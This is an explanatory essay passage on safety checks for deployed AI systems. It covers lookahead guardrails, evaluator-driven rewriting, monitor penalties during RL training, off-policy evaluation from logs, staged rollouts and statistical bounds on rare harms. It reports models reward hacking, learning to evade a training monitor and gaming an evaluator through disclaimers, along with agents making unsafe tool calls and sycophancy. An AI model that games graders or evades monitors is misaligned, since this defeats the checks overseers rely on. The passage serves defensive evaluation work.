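A guardrail must check whether each action leaves the agent able to meet the limit later. Suppose a shopping agent has a budget of \$50 and a cart with items worth \$40, \$30, \$25 and \$10, and can remove two items before checkout. Removing the \$10 item first brings the total closer to the budget, from \$105 to \$95, but the agent can then get no lower than \$55. If it removes the \$40 item first, it can still reach \$35.

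Pandya and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model as a guardrail. In a driving simulation where the model's recovery policy steered throughout, the car reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%. A guardrail with perfect information about the car and the obstacles succeeded in 85.2%.

When the guardrail was used only to correct another driving agent, it also gave the highest success rate for every agent tested. A conventional monitor that stopped the simulation when it predicted a crash had the lowest failure rate, but no more cars reached the goal than without it. That low failure rate is misleading because a real car cannot end the simulation.

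The shopping results are much weaker evidence because they cover only eight starting carts. The guardrail stayed within budget in seven, as did GPT-4o without special training. The guardrail's untrained base model did so in five.

Checking each output doesn't guarantee that each output is safe. In the driving simulation, the monitor flagged only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy then failed. It overestimated what the recovery policy could fix. The method also needs a simulator with reliable outcomes. No simulator can determine whether a customer will feel misled by a food photo, so Uber would again need a learned judge.

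### Rewriting until the guardrail passes

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) describes a guardrail that rewrites failed replies instead of only blocking them. An evaluator scores each reply from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency. If the overall score is below 7, a model rewrites the reply using the evaluator's comments, and the evaluator scores it again.

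Of 4,276 replies from four commercial models, 426 failed. The researchers, who built the system, tried three ways to repair the failed replies, each with up to three attempts. GPT-5.2 separately graded usefulness from 1 to 5.

| Method | Passed on all eight qualities | Passed on five qualities | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attempt without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Original model rewrites with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
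| Separate safety model rewrites with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The five-quality column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, on which more than 80% of all replies failed. Giving the original model feedback helped only modestly. The safety model fixed nearly everything, according to the evaluator, but usefulness fell 22.3% from its original 4.70.

As with Instacart's threshold, high scores on some qualities can make up for low scores on others, so only 10% of replies failed overall even though 93% failed on transparency. The system therefore also needs a minimum score for safety.

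Rewriting against the evaluator's feedback invites gaming because the same evaluator comments on the reply and decides whether the rewrite passes. A model could pass by adding disclaimers and removing specific advice, without making the reply safer. The loss of usefulness is consistent with this, but removing dangerous advice could also make a reply less useful. Verma and colleagues did not have people check the evaluator's scores, so readers cannot tell from the pass rate which repairs succeeded and which gamed the evaluator. The essay-editing experiment shows that the risk is real, since GPT-3.5's scores rose while human grades fell.

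A second evaluator would reduce the risk if, like Uber's final check, it gave the rewriting model no feedback. Verma and colleagues already have a quick and a more thorough version of their evaluator, and the two versions' scores had a correlation of only 0.46. A rewrite tuned to one might therefore fail on the other, although the low correlation could also mean that one of them is inaccurate. For the most serious harms, it would be safer to reject the reply without explaining why and use a fixed safe response instead.

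The system's results on agents are more convincing because people labelled in advance which of the 400 scenarios were safe. Without a guardrail, four models carried out unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of runs. Checking each call before execution lowered this to 7.7%, and letting the agent revise a rejected plan lowered it to 7.1%. Task completion stayed at about 71%, but two thirds of the unsafe calls remained. No agent switched to another unsafe call in 31 plan revisions, which is encouraging, but with so few revisions the true rate could still be about 9%.

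### Penalising suspected hacks during training

A monitor can also act during training by lowering the reward whenever it flags a possible hack. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on programming, medical advice and biographies. The monitors were either language-model judges or *probes*, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

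In the programming task, most runs still ended in reward hacking with a simple penalty. The model learned to produce hacks that the monitor missed, even though the monitor had been accurate before training. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well or better when their mistakes were random. Random mistakes give a model no pattern to exploit, so accuracy on a fixed test is a poor predictor of how well a monitor will work during training.

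A second judge offers only limited protection against reward hacking. Training a model against one judge cut that judge's accuracy on the model's outputs by 43%, and it cut the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training by 30% to 34%. More capable judges lost less accuracy.

Weak penalties did not stop the hacking. Strong penalties suppressed it more effectively but gave the model more reason to evade the monitor. Discarding suspicious examples avoided some of the evasion that penalties caused when used with probes, although hacking still occurred, but brought no benefit with judges.

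Discarding examples with broken tool calls backfired at Cursor, probably because those calls deserved a negative reward. Discarding a successful hack is different because it removes a positive reward the agent did not deserve.

Using easier programming problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on an easier set ended in hacking, compared with all runs on the hard set. A model that can solve more problems gets more reward from honest attempts, so it gains less by hacking.

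Wong and colleagues combined these lessons in the other two tasks. In medical advice, hacking fell to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In biographies, an improved judge suppressed hacking, but an improved probe barely helped. These results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about. Developers can often close loopholes they know about, so monitors matter most for unknown ones, where their performance is less certain.

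### Estimating live results from old logs

Limits and monitors in training can fail unnoticed, so a new version also needs tests before release. *Off-policy evaluation* uses logs from the current version to estimate how a new one would perform with real users. It gives more weight to logged actions that the new version would take more often than the current one.

Suppose the log contains $n$ cases. In case $i$, the old version $\pi_0$ saw the input $x_i$, took action $a_i$ and produced the outcome $r_i$, which might be a rating or a complaint. The estimate for the new version $\pi$ is

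$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}.$$

For example, suppose an assistant gives short answers 80% of the time and detailed ones 20% of the time. In 1,000 cases, users complain about 40 of the 800 short answers and 2 of the 200 detailed ones, an overall rate of 4.2%. The new version would give short answers 40% of the time, so each short answer gets a weight of 0.5 and each detailed one a weight of 3. The estimated complaint rate is $(40 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 3)/1000 = 2.6\%$. No user has to try the new version, but nearly a quarter of the estimate depends on two complaints.

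The method fails when the new version often does something that the old one rarely did. If an action's probability rises from 0.1% to 50%, its weight is 500. A log of 1,000 cases contains about one example, which then counts for half of the total weight. The *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

falls from 1,000 to about 4. There is also a 37% chance that the log contains no example at all. In that case the remaining weights are all equal, so the effective sample size is a reassuring 1,000 although the log reveals nothing about half of what the new version does. The average weight exposes the problem, because it is about 0.5 when it should be close to 1.

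Long outputs make this worse because a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the new version is just 2% more likely to choose each of 500 tokens, the reply's weight is about 20,000. The method therefore suits Uber's router, which chooses between two options, better than it suits a chatbot. Even for the router, it works only if the old version sometimes chose each option for similar photos.

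Reward hacking often involves new behaviour, about which old logs are least informative. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tests this with a small language model that plays Wordle. For a harmless change to the model, the score estimated from logs was 0.397, within the range of 0.385 to 0.401 in actual play. The effective sample size was practically zero for every hacking version tested, but it was also very low for the version with the greatest real improvement. A low value can therefore reveal that a model has changed, but not whether the change is bad. The experiment used one training seed and models deliberately trained to hack.

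The post recommends using such estimates to decide which versions to test first. It cites work at the advertising company Criteo and the payments company Adyen that uses them to screen versions before live tests. A good estimate with enough coverage can justify a small live test, while poor coverage is a reason to keep that test especially small.

### A small first rollout

In a staged rollout, a new version first serves a small share of users, and the developer expands the release only if the guardrail metrics stay within their limits. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies a day and 0.5% of the new version's replies are harmful. A full release would produce 5,000 harmful replies on the first day, while a release to 1% of users would produce about 50. If reviewers checked 600 random replies from the small release, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

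The first users to get the update should be a random sample, since volunteers and employees may use the product differently. Other users should keep the old version over the same period so that effects of the news or the season aren't mistaken for effects of the update. The stage must also last long enough for the harm to appear, since one day may be enough to detect crashes but not bad career advice.

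In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation. At that rate, a rollout to 1,000 people would include only about 20 vulnerable users, so reviewers would need to sample that group separately.

### Showing that harm has not increased

Suppose reviewers find 20 harmful replies among 1,000 from the old version and 26 among 1,000 from the new one. The difference of 0.6 percentage points is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the new version is as safe, because the sample is too small to rule out a substantial increase.

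A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the new version. The developer decides in advance on the largest acceptable increase in harm, $\delta$, and releases the version only if

$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_0 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n_0}} < \delta.$$

Here $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ are the observed harm rates of the new and old versions, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sample sizes. The left side is the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the increase in harm rate. In the example it is 1.7 percentage points, so the new version fails if the developer accepts an increase of at most 0.5 points.

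Such a test can need many labels. If both versions have a true harm rate of 2%, the developer needs about 9,700 labelled replies from each for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.5 percentage points. With fewer labels, the developer will often reject a version that is no worse. A wider margin would require fewer labels, but the developer would have to openly accept a larger possible increase in the harm rate.

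Small increases in harm can also add up over many releases, so the developer should compare each version with a fixed older one, as with Composer's editing rate, or set an absolute limit. Each candidate also needs fresh labels because reused labels, like a reused benchmark, become less reliable as developers tune against them.

The test protects only against harms that the developer measures, so it would not have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update.

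### Zero harms in 3,000 samples

For rare, serious harms, reviewers may find no cases at all. If the true harm rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the sample cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Finding no harms in 3,000 samples supports only the claim that the harm rate is below about 0.1%. At a million replies a day, that still allows up to 1,000 harmful ones. To support a limit of one in a million, reviewers would need about three million samples with no harms.

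This calculation holds only if reviewers recognise every harm and the samples represent actual use. If reviewers catch only 80% of harms, the bound for 3,000 samples rises to about 0.125%. If the samples are 10 replies from each of 300 users, the bound may be much weaker, because one user's conversations tend to be similar.

Sampling alone therefore cannot establish that a very rare harm is rare enough. A developer can get stronger assurance by removing the agent's ability to cause the harm, for example by giving a photo-editing agent only exposure and colour controls. Where that would make the agent useless, a person can approve the riskiest actions before they take effect.
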